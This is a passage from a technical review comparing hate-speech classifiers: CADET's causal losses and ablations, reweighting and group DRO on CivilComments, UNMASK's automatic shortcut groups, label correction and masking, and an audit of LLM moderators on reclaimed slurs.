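Two further comparisons provide little evidence about causal methods. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, has identical scores in both directions on three datasets, even though the test posts differ. Llama Prompt Guard 2 found almost no hate, but Meta built it for a different task, detecting attempts to override a language model's instructions.

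ISHate, the dataset by Ocampo and colleagues, has 1,238 implicit hateful posts, but the ISHate files labelled "implicit" in *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)* contain about 32,500 hateful posts. The number of harmless posts across all the ISHate files is close to that in the original dataset. Most of the hateful posts are therefore probably altered copies, so CADET's score of 0.96 on this dataset is based on far fewer independent examples than the size of the test suggests.

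### What removing the losses shows

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a method to find out what each contributes. These are some of the results for CADET:

| Losses removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Reconstruction and KL | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual consistency | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual consistency and reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
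| Adversarial, reconstruction, cycle consistency and KL | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| All except task and KL | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Removing seven losses does less harm than removing counterfactual consistency alone. Removing reconstruction lowers the score by 13 points, but removing KL as well reverses the whole drop. Losses can interact, so their effects need not add up, but a pattern this irregular suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and the ablation table gives no margins of error. Zhao and colleagues say the lowest score, 0.70, comes from a version without any of the core losses, but that version still has the target, style, orthogonality and consistency losses.

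The first row is identical to CADET's result on AbuseEval's explicit tweets, which suggests that the ablation used this test. If so, the ablation measured only how many hateful tweets each version caught, because precision can hardly fall below 0.98 when 98% of the tweets are hateful. A program that flagged every tweet would score higher than every weakened version.

In the last row, only the task and KL losses remain, so CADET is close to an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, yet it scores 0.89 where the RoBERTa baseline scored 0.65. The losses that define the causal method are absent, so they can't explain the difference. The most obvious possible explanation is balanced training. Using the full set of losses adds another 0.10, which brings CADET to the score a classifier would get by flagging everything.

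### Hateful posts in milder words

Changing the style of individual posts avoids some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicit hateful tweets in an implicit style and kept the 375 rewrites that preserved meaning and target. They used these to test classifiers trained only on explicit hate. CADET scored 0.76, HateWATCH 0.68, PEACE 0.63, HateBERT 0.56 and HateXplain 0.55.

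They also created harmless versions to check that the classifiers weren't flagging text just because it was reworded, but left them out of the scores. Macro-F1 can't exceed 0.50 when the test contains only hateful posts, so these figures must be a different metric. If they are F1 for hate, precision must be 1 and recall is F1/(2 − F1). CADET would then have caught 61% of the posts, or about 230, and HateWATCH 52%, or about 193.

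A gap of 37 posts is probably too large to be chance. It could mean that CADET recognises intent better when the wording is mild, or that it flags more posts of every kind. The harmless versions could distinguish between these explanations, but the scores don't include them. The test also covers only the rewrites that passed inspection, all written by GPT-4, whose insinuations may be more uniform than people's.

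### Why data alone cannot identify the parts

Even a perfect score would not show that the "intent" part contains intent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably separate the factors behind unlabeled data unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

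A simple case shows why. Suppose that intent m and style s are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other numbers:

**a = (m + s)/√2 and b = (m − s)/√2**

Like m and s, a and b are independent and standard normal. A generator that takes a and b can first recover m and s from them, so it can produce the same posts with the same frequencies as a generator that takes m and s directly. No amount of unlabelled text can therefore show whether a model has learned m and s or a and b.

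The difference matters when someone tries to change only the style. A post with m = 1 and s = 0 has a = 0.71 and b = 0.71. Raising s to 1 with the same intent gives a = 1.41 and b = 0. Both numbers change, so a model that has learned a and b has no single number for style that can be changed on its own. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) describes the general construction. For any set of independent continuous factors, there is a second set that fits the data equally well, and changing one factor in the second set changes every factor in the first.

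Disentanglement may still be possible despite the theorem. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit, but argues that researchers should state those assumptions openly. The theorem also does not directly apply to CADET, which has labels for hate and style, and sometimes for the target. That leaves open whether these labels are enough to make disentanglement work.

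Training CADET's intent part on hate labels encourages it to encode anything that predicts hate, including slurs when they predict it. Zhao and colleagues plotted the four parts and found that hateful and harmless posts form separate clusters only in the intent part. Since CADET trains only that part to predict the label, this would happen whether it contained intent, slurs or both. A more revealing test would be to train a small classifier to predict style from the intent part. If it did well, the intent part would still contain information about style.

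### What the style labels contain

Style labels could help if they varied independently of hate. According to the data card, the label comes from Perspective API in three of the datasets. The program averages six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat, and calls the style explicit if the average is at least 0.4. These invented scores show what can go wrong:

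| Post | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Identity attack | Insult | Profanity | Threat | Average | Style label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing about a late bus | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.39 | Implicit |
| Attack on a religious group without swearing | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Explicit |

Identity attacks and threats are close to what the hate label is meant to capture, so a model that removes this "style" from its intent part may remove evidence of hate with it. The score also differs from what human annotators meant by "explicit", since only 17% of the posts in AbuseEval's explicit files reach the threshold.

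A second style label in the data card records whether a post came from an explicit or an implicit file. The label has the same value for every post in a training file, so a model can't learn from it how the styles differ. In DynaHate, both style labels have this problem. Training data with no implicit posts provides no evidence about what the implicit value should mean, though Zhao and colleagues suggest that CADET can generalise from a single style because style has only two values.

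A model needs hateful and harmless posts in both styles to learn style separately from intent. This requirement resembles the overlap that Veitch and colleagues require for their invariance penalties. AbuseEval's explicit training file has about 28 harmless posts, so one of the four combinations is almost missing.

The target part may be poorly identified too. In two examples that Zhao and colleagues present as successes, CADET predicts immigration status and race as the targets, but with probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.10. It gives the same posts probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 of being hateful, so its hate prediction evidently doesn't depend on a confident prediction of the target.

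### Harmless posts that contain slurs

A method can find more implicit hate without flagging fewer harmless uses of slurs. In the earlier example, a slur's presence added 2.30 to a post's log-odds of hate, and its absence subtracted 0.33. If a new method removed only the effect of absence, the implicitly hateful post's probability of hate would rise from 0.47 to 0.55, and the classifier would now catch it. The post with the reclaimed slur would stay at 0.53, and the classifier would still flag it. A test on posts without slurs would show the improvement but not the remaining error.

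None of the four studies reports a false positive rate for harmless uses of slurs, but two of their tests offer some indirect evidence. The Reddit data in the HateWATCH experiments come from a corpus of slur usage in which 61% of the posts count as harmless. When Sheth and colleagues trained HateWATCH on other platforms and tested it on these posts, its macro-F1 was between 0.54 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for HateBERT. HateWATCH was at least as good as HateBERT in every case, but still far from reliable at telling an attack from another use of the same word.

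DynaHate offers a more direct comparison because Zhao and colleagues split it by whether a post contains overt slurs or epithets. Assuming that they sorted harmless posts by the same rule, and that the reported precision and recall are for hate, the error rates follow from the size of each test:

| Training posts | Test posts | Classifier | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
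| With slurs | Without slurs | RoBERTa | 11% | 39% |
| With slurs | Without slurs | CADET | 19% | 12% |
| Without slurs | With slurs | RoBERTa | 12% | 13% |
| Without slurs | With slurs | CADET | 7% | 24% |

On test posts that contain slurs, CADET misses less hate than RoBERTa but wrongly flags more harmless posts, about 184 of 759 compared with 96. Its F1 is slightly higher, at 0.91 against 0.90, because two-thirds of the test posts are hateful. On a platform where most uses of a slur are friendly or report someone else's abuse, RoBERTa would make fewer mistakes.

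## Rebalancing and reweighting as a simpler alternative

Balanced training may explain much of CADET's advantage over ordinary classifiers. If it does, a developer could get most of the benefit without a causal model, by changing which posts the classifier learns from or how much each post counts.

### What weighting does to a cue

Take the training set with 1,000 hateful posts, 300 of them with a slur, and 1,000 harmless posts, 30 of them with the slur. Label and slur together define four groups. A developer can weight the posts so that every group counts equally:

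| Group | Posts | Weight of each post | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with the slur | 300 | 1.67 | 500 |
| Hateful, without it | 700 | 0.71 | 500 |
| Harmless, with the slur | 30 | 16.67 | 500 |
| Harmless, without it | 970 | 0.52 | 500 |

After weighting, the slur is equally common under both labels, so its contribution to the log-odds of hate falls from 2.30 to zero. Editors get the same balance by writing an opposite-label copy of every post and keeping every slur, but weighting only requires knowing which posts contain the slur.

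Weighting also doesn't force two versions of a post to get the same score. A classifier can still learn that "You are a [slur]" is hateful and "You are a Muslim" is not, a distinction that a strong pairing penalty removes.

The drawback is that 30 posts now carry a quarter of the total weight, and a large model can memorise them without learning what makes them harmless.

### A benchmark built on identity groups

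Researchers often compare such methods on CivilComments-WILDS, a dataset of about 450,000 comments on news articles. It is part of a benchmark that *WILDS* (2020) introduced to test classifiers on data that differ from their training data. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowdworkers also marked mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity form separate groups, 16 in all, and the main score is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

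Group-robust training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), targets this score directly. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the group where the classifier does worst:

**minimise over classifiers: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)**

The program raises the weight of groups with high loss during training. *WILDS* tested this and other methods on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The scores are several years old and are a poor guide to current models, but they can be used to compare training methods.

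| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO with the two labels as groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Four methods with groups based on label and mention of Black people | 88.7–89.9% | 65.6–70.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from balancing the labels, which uses no information about identity. The standard classifier missed many toxic comments. Balancing raises the predicted log-odds of toxicity equally for every comment, so lowering the classification threshold would have much the same effect. The 13-point rise in worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classifier relies less on group names.

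It also lowered average accuracy, adding about 3,200 errors on the 133,782 test comments. With group DRO on the two labels, the classifier still wrongly flagged 27.8% of non-toxic comments that mention Black people, compared with 7.4% of those that mention Christians.

A good worst-group score may not hold for smaller groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) also formed groups from comments that mention two identities, which makes 72 groups. Worst-group performance fell for every method, including group DRO trained with the identity labels.

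### Do invariance penalties add anything?

Two of the four methods in the last row of the table add a penalty to reweighting. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features from which the same final classifier is best in every group, on the theory that a cause of the label predicts it equally well in all of them. CORAL makes the model's representations of different groups statistically similar. Both did about as well as reweighting alone, and the best settings found for each used the smallest penalty tried.

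This is weak evidence against causal objectives because each group contains only one label, which makes the groups unsuitable for testing them. In a group where every comment is toxic, the best classifier calls everything toxic, so there is no stable relationship for IRM to learn. CORAL pushes the model to represent toxic and non-toxic comments alike. *WILDS* mentions an earlier proof of concept in which IRM helped minority groups, on a simplified version of the data with artificial groups.

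*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a better result for Fish, a related method which favours model updates that reduce the loss in several groups at once. Over three training runs, Fish's worst-group accuracy averaged 4 points above the best of the benchmark's original methods, and its average accuracy was close to that of standard training. Some invariance methods may therefore improve on reweighting, but by much less than the 13 points gained by balancing the labels.

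### Training twice, or retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs to know which group each training comment belongs to. A method called Just Train Twice uses the classifier's mistakes instead, as Jiang's contrastive method does:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way.
2. List the training posts it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier, multiplying the loss on the listed posts by a number λ greater than 1.

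If the first classifier relies on slurs, the list should include many reclaimed uses and many hateful posts without slurs. It will also include mislabelled posts, and the second classifier will then try harder to fit the wrong labels. The method fails when the first classifier makes too few mistakes. *UNMASK* left it out of its CivilComments tests for this reason, because BERT's error rate was only about 3%. (This must be the rate on training comments, since BERT got 7.4% of the test comments wrong.)

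Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. The earlier layers of a network turn a post into a list of numbers z, and the last layer computes the log-odds w·z + b. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) proposes training the whole network in the standard way, freezing everything except w and b, and refitting those on a small dataset without the spurious correlation. The method, deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network has already learned the genuine features in standard training and only weights them badly. With hand-labelled identity groups, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments.

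Later work questions that assumption. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on medical data and finds that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that a network can discard important information before the last layer, and improves worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer. If BERT's final representation encodes that a post contains a slur but not that the writer is quoting someone, no choice of w and b can separate a quotation from an attack.

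### How UNMASK finds the groups

Someone still has to define the groups. Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava designed *UNMASK* (August 2026) to do this without human labels for identity. It works in four stages:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4o reads small batches of comments without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, for instance by checking for words on a list.
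2. **Statistical filtering.** The program removes faulty and duplicate rules and keeps those that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. On CivilComments, 1,695 suggestions shrank to 223 distinct rules, from which the program selected ten.
3. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove a pattern while preserving the label. The rule itself confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern passes if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount of more than 3 percentage points.
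4. **Balancing.** Each confirmed rule divides the training comments into four groups, by label and by whether the pattern is present. The program samples the four equally, pools the samples for all the rules, and retrains the last layer on them.

All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows how much removing each one lowered the predicted probability of toxicity, in percentage points.

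| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | 46.3 | 45.2 |
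| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

These figures are upper limits because the edits removed all the patterns in a comment together, so a comment that lost both an insult and a group's name counts towards both effects. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

*UNMASK* tested 13 patterns on film reviews, each a group of words like "terrible" or "superb", and confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are what a sentiment label measures. Insults are likewise what a toxicity label measures, yet they had the largest effect of all. An insult is also hard to remove from a toxic comment without making the comment non-toxic, and the human audit covered only five edits per pattern.

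### What the balanced groups achieved

*UNMASK* compares several ways of using the confirmed rules, with these worst-group accuracies on CivilComments:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Training alongside a model that sees only the patterns | 66.0% | 64.9% |
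| Patterns erased from the representation | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The automatic groups matched the 70.1% from hand-labelled groups. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Retraining the last layer also beat erasing the patterns from the model's representation by 6 to 8 points. Erasing them is a direct way to make a classifier ignore a cue.

The choice of rules made a difference. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the last-layer retraining with groups based on the ten single words most associated with toxicity, all of them insults, and BERT's worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%. With the language model's suggestions but no statistical filter, it was 65.1%. Both scores varied widely between runs. The comparison doesn't include balancing the labels alone, which had already raised the smaller DistilBERT to 69.2%, so the rules may add only a few points to label balancing.

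The same rules can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When BERT was trained alongside a model that is given only the patterns, using *UNMASK*'s rules instead of simpler ways of finding patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points. It also made BERT less accurate on toxic comments about each identity, by up to 5.9 points. Fewer people who mention their identity would have a comment wrongly flagged, but more abuse of the same groups would get through.

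### Identity groups don't measure reliance on slurs

The 16 groups in CivilComments-WILDS are based on whom a comment mentions, not on how it is worded. The test data include 3,335 non-toxic comments that mention Black people. Suppose 67 of these (2%) contain a reclaimed slur. A classifier that flagged all 67 would lose at most 2 points of accuracy on that group, and its worst-group score might not fall at all. The benchmark could also fail to show that a classifier overlooks politely worded abuse, if most toxic comments in each group are openly insulting.

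To measure reliance on slurs, a developer can group examples by label and by whether they contain a slur, as in the first table of this section. Groups based on tone are harder to find automatically, and *UNMASK* lists style bias among the shortcuts it can't detect.

### Filtering and debiasing on tweets with slurs

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured errors on slurs and swear words. They combined the hateful and abusive tweets in the Founta dataset into one "toxic" class and trained RoBERTa using two kinds of methods.

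The first kind targets known cues. During training, a simple model that sees only words from a list makes its own prediction, and the program combines it with RoBERTa's:

**combined log-odds = RoBERTa's log-odds + weight × log-odds from the listed words**

When the listed words in a tweet already predict its label, little error remains for RoBERTa to learn from, so it learns mostly from the other tweets. After training, the developer discards the simple model. The method is similar to reweighting because tweets whose labels match the cue count for less in training.

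The second kind, filtering, keeps a third of the training tweets and needs no list. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly. Another method keeps the tweets that are hardest for RoBERTa, those whose correct label it gives a low probability throughout training. The table shows the share of harmless tweets that each classifier flagged.

| Training | With a group's name | With a slur | With a swear word | Overall accuracy |
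|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Combined with a swear-word model | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 89.7% |
| Combined with a model of all listed words | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% | 90.4% |
| Random third | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% | 93.9% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% | 94.5% |

Filtering barely changed the errors on swear words. Even in the hardest third of the tweets, swearing was still a strong predictor of the toxic label, with a correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.67 in the full dataset. The combined models reduced these errors by about a third but lost 4 to 5 points of overall accuracy. Part of that loss is expected because the label is toxicity, not hate.

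The figures for slurs are much less certain than they look. The test set has 553 tweets with a slur or similar term, and the percentages are consistent with only 14 of them being harmless. On that count, standard training flagged 12 of the 14, and the best method flagged 10. If the training data are similar, only about one in forty tweets with a slur is harmless, so filtering and reweighting have few harmless examples to use.

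Zhou and colleagues also found many annotation errors in the test set. Filtering doesn't correct such errors, and keeping the hardest tweets may leave a higher proportion of them, since wrong labels are hard to predict. Every classifier did poorly on a separate set of sentences in which the toxic ones contain almost no swear words, though the combined models did better than standard training. Filtering did not improve on standard training there.

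### What relabelling achieved

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting the labels for dialect. They had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the 50 changes they checked.

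After standard training, RoBERTa flagged 16.8% of the harmless tweets in African American English. Training on the hardest third lowered this to 13.7%, and training on the corrected labels lowered it to 12.7%. The corrected labels had a larger advantage on tweets by people who had reported their race. After standard training, the classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people, a gap of 5.4 points. Training on the corrected labels narrowed the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hardest third left it at 5.3. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

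The result supports fixing labels before changing the training method, but only for dialect. GPT-3 also removed some swear words when it rewrote tweets, so the label corrections are partly about swearing. Zhou and colleagues didn't extend the method to slurs or group names, because replacing them can change what a tweet means. They also warn against using the automatic version of the method in practice.

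### Separating artefacts from useful words

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, asked which words a classifier should be allowed to use. They found the 200 words and word fragments most associated with hate across datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and two annotators sorted them into four types:

| | About an identity | Not about an identity |
|---|---|---|
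| **Useful** | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | Swear words, "kill" |
| **Spurious** | "Muslim", "women" | "people", "RT" (the mark of a retweet) |

They then trained BERT on each platform and tested it on the other three. One method deleted the spurious words from the training posts, and another replaced them all with the same placeholder. Averaged over the twelve pairs of platforms, their results come to:

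| Training | Macro-F1 | Harmless posts with identity terms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Most ambiguous third of the posts | 62.8 | 26.0% |
| Spurious identity terms deleted | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Spurious identity terms masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking halved the false positives but lowered F1 by 2 points. It may work better than deletion because the classifier learns to associate hate with the placeholder, which never appears in a real post. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that deletion can shift the association to neighbouring words.

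The method is designed to leave reliance on slurs unchanged, because it treats every slur as useful, even a reclaimed one. Masking group names may even increase this reliance. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, penalising group names seems to have increased reliance on "bastard". The false positive rate is calculated only on posts with spurious identity terms, so it would reflect little of any such increase.

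### Balancing expressions across contexts

Weighting can't help with combinations that the training data lack. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) generated the missing combinations. They took posts from PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators marked the part of each post that names a target, makes a threat or compares people to something less than human. They then used language models to turn these parts into U-PLEAD, a set of about 364,000 new posts. Every hostile expression appears equally often with every target and under every label, so "are terrorists" occurs as often in harmless posts as in hateful ones. To predict the label, a model has to use information about who is attacked and whether the writer endorses the attack.

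A model trained on PLEAD did need this variety. Gemma, an open-weight language model, recognised the threat in "should be shot" when the post was an open attack but missed it when the post reported what other people believe.

Calabrese and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the PLEAD training posts with synthetic ones and tested the models on new combinations of targets and expressions. Gemma's F1 for classifying posts rose from 46.2 to 49.2, and a Llama model's rose from 46.8 to 49.5. These gains are small, and only about 76% of the test labels are correct. When the models also had to mark the parts of each post, Gemma's score for that task nearly doubled, from 23.0 to 45.0.

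Balancing also lowered scores on ordinary PLEAD posts, by about 12 points for the models that only classified and by less than 2 points for the models that marked parts. The larger drop suggests that the models that only classified had been relying on the correlations that U-PLEAD removes. The models that marked parts also did worse than before on two tests made up entirely of harmless posts, in which the writer objects to a hostile remark. They had become better at spotting hostile expressions, and a fixed rule then labeled some of the posts as hate because of those expressions.

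### Comparison with the causal methods

| Method | What it requires | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | People or a model to rewrite posts | BERT's macro-F1 on another source rose from 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Logit pairing | A list of interchangeable group names | Score gap between groups fell from 0.140 to 0.002 |
| CADET | Style labels, sometimes target labels, and nine losses | F1 rose on most cross-style tests, with unequal class balance |
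| Label balancing | Nothing beyond the labels | Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2% |
| Last-layer retraining with automatic groups | Two language models to find and check patterns | Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% |
| Masking identity terms | A list of words | False positives on identity terms fell from 23.6% to 11.8% |

The effects are measured on different scales, so they can't be ranked, but the costs clearly differ. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on human edits for two tasks. One run of *UNMASK* to find and test patterns in natural language inference cost $9.54 in language-model fees, and retraining a model's last layer takes little computing power. Label balancing costs almost nothing, so any causal method should have to outperform it.

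Several research teams could have compared causal or counterfactual training with rebalancing or reweighting alone, but didn't. Zhao and colleagues trained CADET with balanced sampling but do not report results for a RoBERTa classifier trained with it. Ravuru and Srivastava had both edited comments and balanced groups for the same data, but deliberately kept the edits out of training, so *UNMASK* doesn't show which would have helped more. Sen and colleagues compared edited pairs with an equal number of original posts, but not with original posts weighted so that slurs and group names no longer predict the label.

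## Large language models as moderators

A platform can now use a large language model, such as GPT-4o or Llama, as its moderator instead of training a classifier with edited pairs, penalties or rebalancing. Given a written policy and a post, the model predicts whether the post breaks the policy, so the platform can change a rule by rewriting a sentence rather than relabelling thousands of posts. But during training the model already learned how people use slurs, and rewriting the policy may not undo what it learned.

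### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API, for years the standard trained classifier, will shut down after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the API, attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It scored each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addressed or what came before it, so a friendly use of a slur and an attack in the same words got the same score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers that researchers could cite. When one team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic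 to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

The closure affects research on style because Zhao and colleagues took the style labels for three of their datasets from Perspective scores, and from 2027 nobody will be able to label new posts the same way. Researchers can still check old results using the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

Some of Perspective's errors may outlast it because developers, including teams at Google and DeepMind, used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Perspective wrongly flags many reclaimed slurs and much African American English, so this filtering leaves the models fewer harmless examples of both to learn from. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test how much this affects moderation. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was also trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its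 documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### From labels to a written policy

ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, shows how a policy prompt works:

1. The developer writes a policy. ShieldGemma's standard hate speech policy prohibits content that targets people's identity, explicitly mentions racial slurs, and allows positive references to a protected group.
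2. The model reads the policy and the post, and has to answer whether the post violates the policy.
3. A program turns the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No" into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The developer chooses a threshold for that score.

A prompt can state in one sentence a rule that a list of words can't express, such as Meta's exception for people who use a slur about themselves. Ideally, adding that sentence would lower the scores of reclaimed uses only. If it lowers the score of every post with a slur by the same amount, the effect is the same as raising the threshold for those posts.

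Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt now defines hate, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its model versions.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists fewer wrongful removals and better explanations among the possible benefits. It also warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Board has had confidential access to Meta's system and plans to publish guidance.

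Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which smaller, faster models handle most posts and a language model handles the difficult ones. This arrangement can leave some of the older classifier's errors uncorrected. In the invented scores at the start, the proud spouse's post got 0.85 and the polite stereotype 0.20. If the small classifier passes on only posts that score above 0.5, the language model can correct the error on the spouse's post but never receives the stereotype.

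### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested whether such systems can tell reclaimed slurs from attacks. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for an anti-Black, a homophobic and a misogynistic slur. At least five annotators from the relevant community labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses and the rest derogatory.

The audit covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems and Perspective API. The general-purpose models could answer "reclaimed" or "derogatory" directly. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did so too, in addition to its usual scores. For the others, Chance and Chang had to convert a different kind of output:

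| System | What it returns | Counted as "derogatory" if |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Probability that the post violates a policy | Above 0.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a type of hazard | Unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | Harmful |
| Perspective API | Identity-attack score | Above 0.7 |

They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa:

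**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the misogynistic slur. For the anti-Black slur, every system except Llama 3 scored below zero, and Llama 3 reached only 0.04. None of the systems did well on this slur, but the negative values don't show that they did worse than chance, because with 100 posts per slur, a kappa near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2.

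WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, so the few posts it let through, roughly a dozen, must all have been derogatory. Its accuracy was 37%, lower than the 41% it would have reached by flagging everything. Agreement expected by chance was about 42%, which gives a kappa of roughly −0.08.

Models built for moderation weren't consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, while WildGuard did worse than WildChat. Whether a platform removes a reclaimed slur could therefore depend on which model it uses.

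LlamaGuard 3 is the clearest sign that the dependence on slurs doesn't come from the written policy. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use within a group doesn't meet this definition, yet LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and homophobic slurs at high rates, nearly always as hate. ShieldGemma is less clear because its policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, so it may be following its instructions when it flags them.

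The systems also missed some attacks. Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the misogynistic slur a hate score near zero, but gave many reclaimed posts elevated scores for hate and harassment.

### What adding definitions changed

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the systems through their prompts. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. The average change in its violation scores shows how this happened:

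| Slur | Reclaimed uses | Derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Misogynistic | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |

Scores for the anti-Black slur fell almost as much in attacks as in reclaimed uses, and scores for the misogynistic slur fell more in attacks. Chance and Chang conclude that the statement lowered scores in general without helping ShieldGemma tell the two uses apart. The results for these two slurs fit that conclusion, but scores fell more for reclaimed uses overall, which suggests that ShieldGemma may have become somewhat better at distinguishing the two uses of the homophobic slur.

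Even with the added statement, ShieldGemma's higher F1 was below 0.74, the score a program would get by labelling every post "reclaimed", since most of the posts are reclaimed uses. On a platform where most uses of a slur are attacks, the same drop in scores could do more harm than good.

The text-generating models got a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed answers were more often wrong than right. Always answering "reclaimed" would give 59% accuracy, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, both only with the longer prompt.

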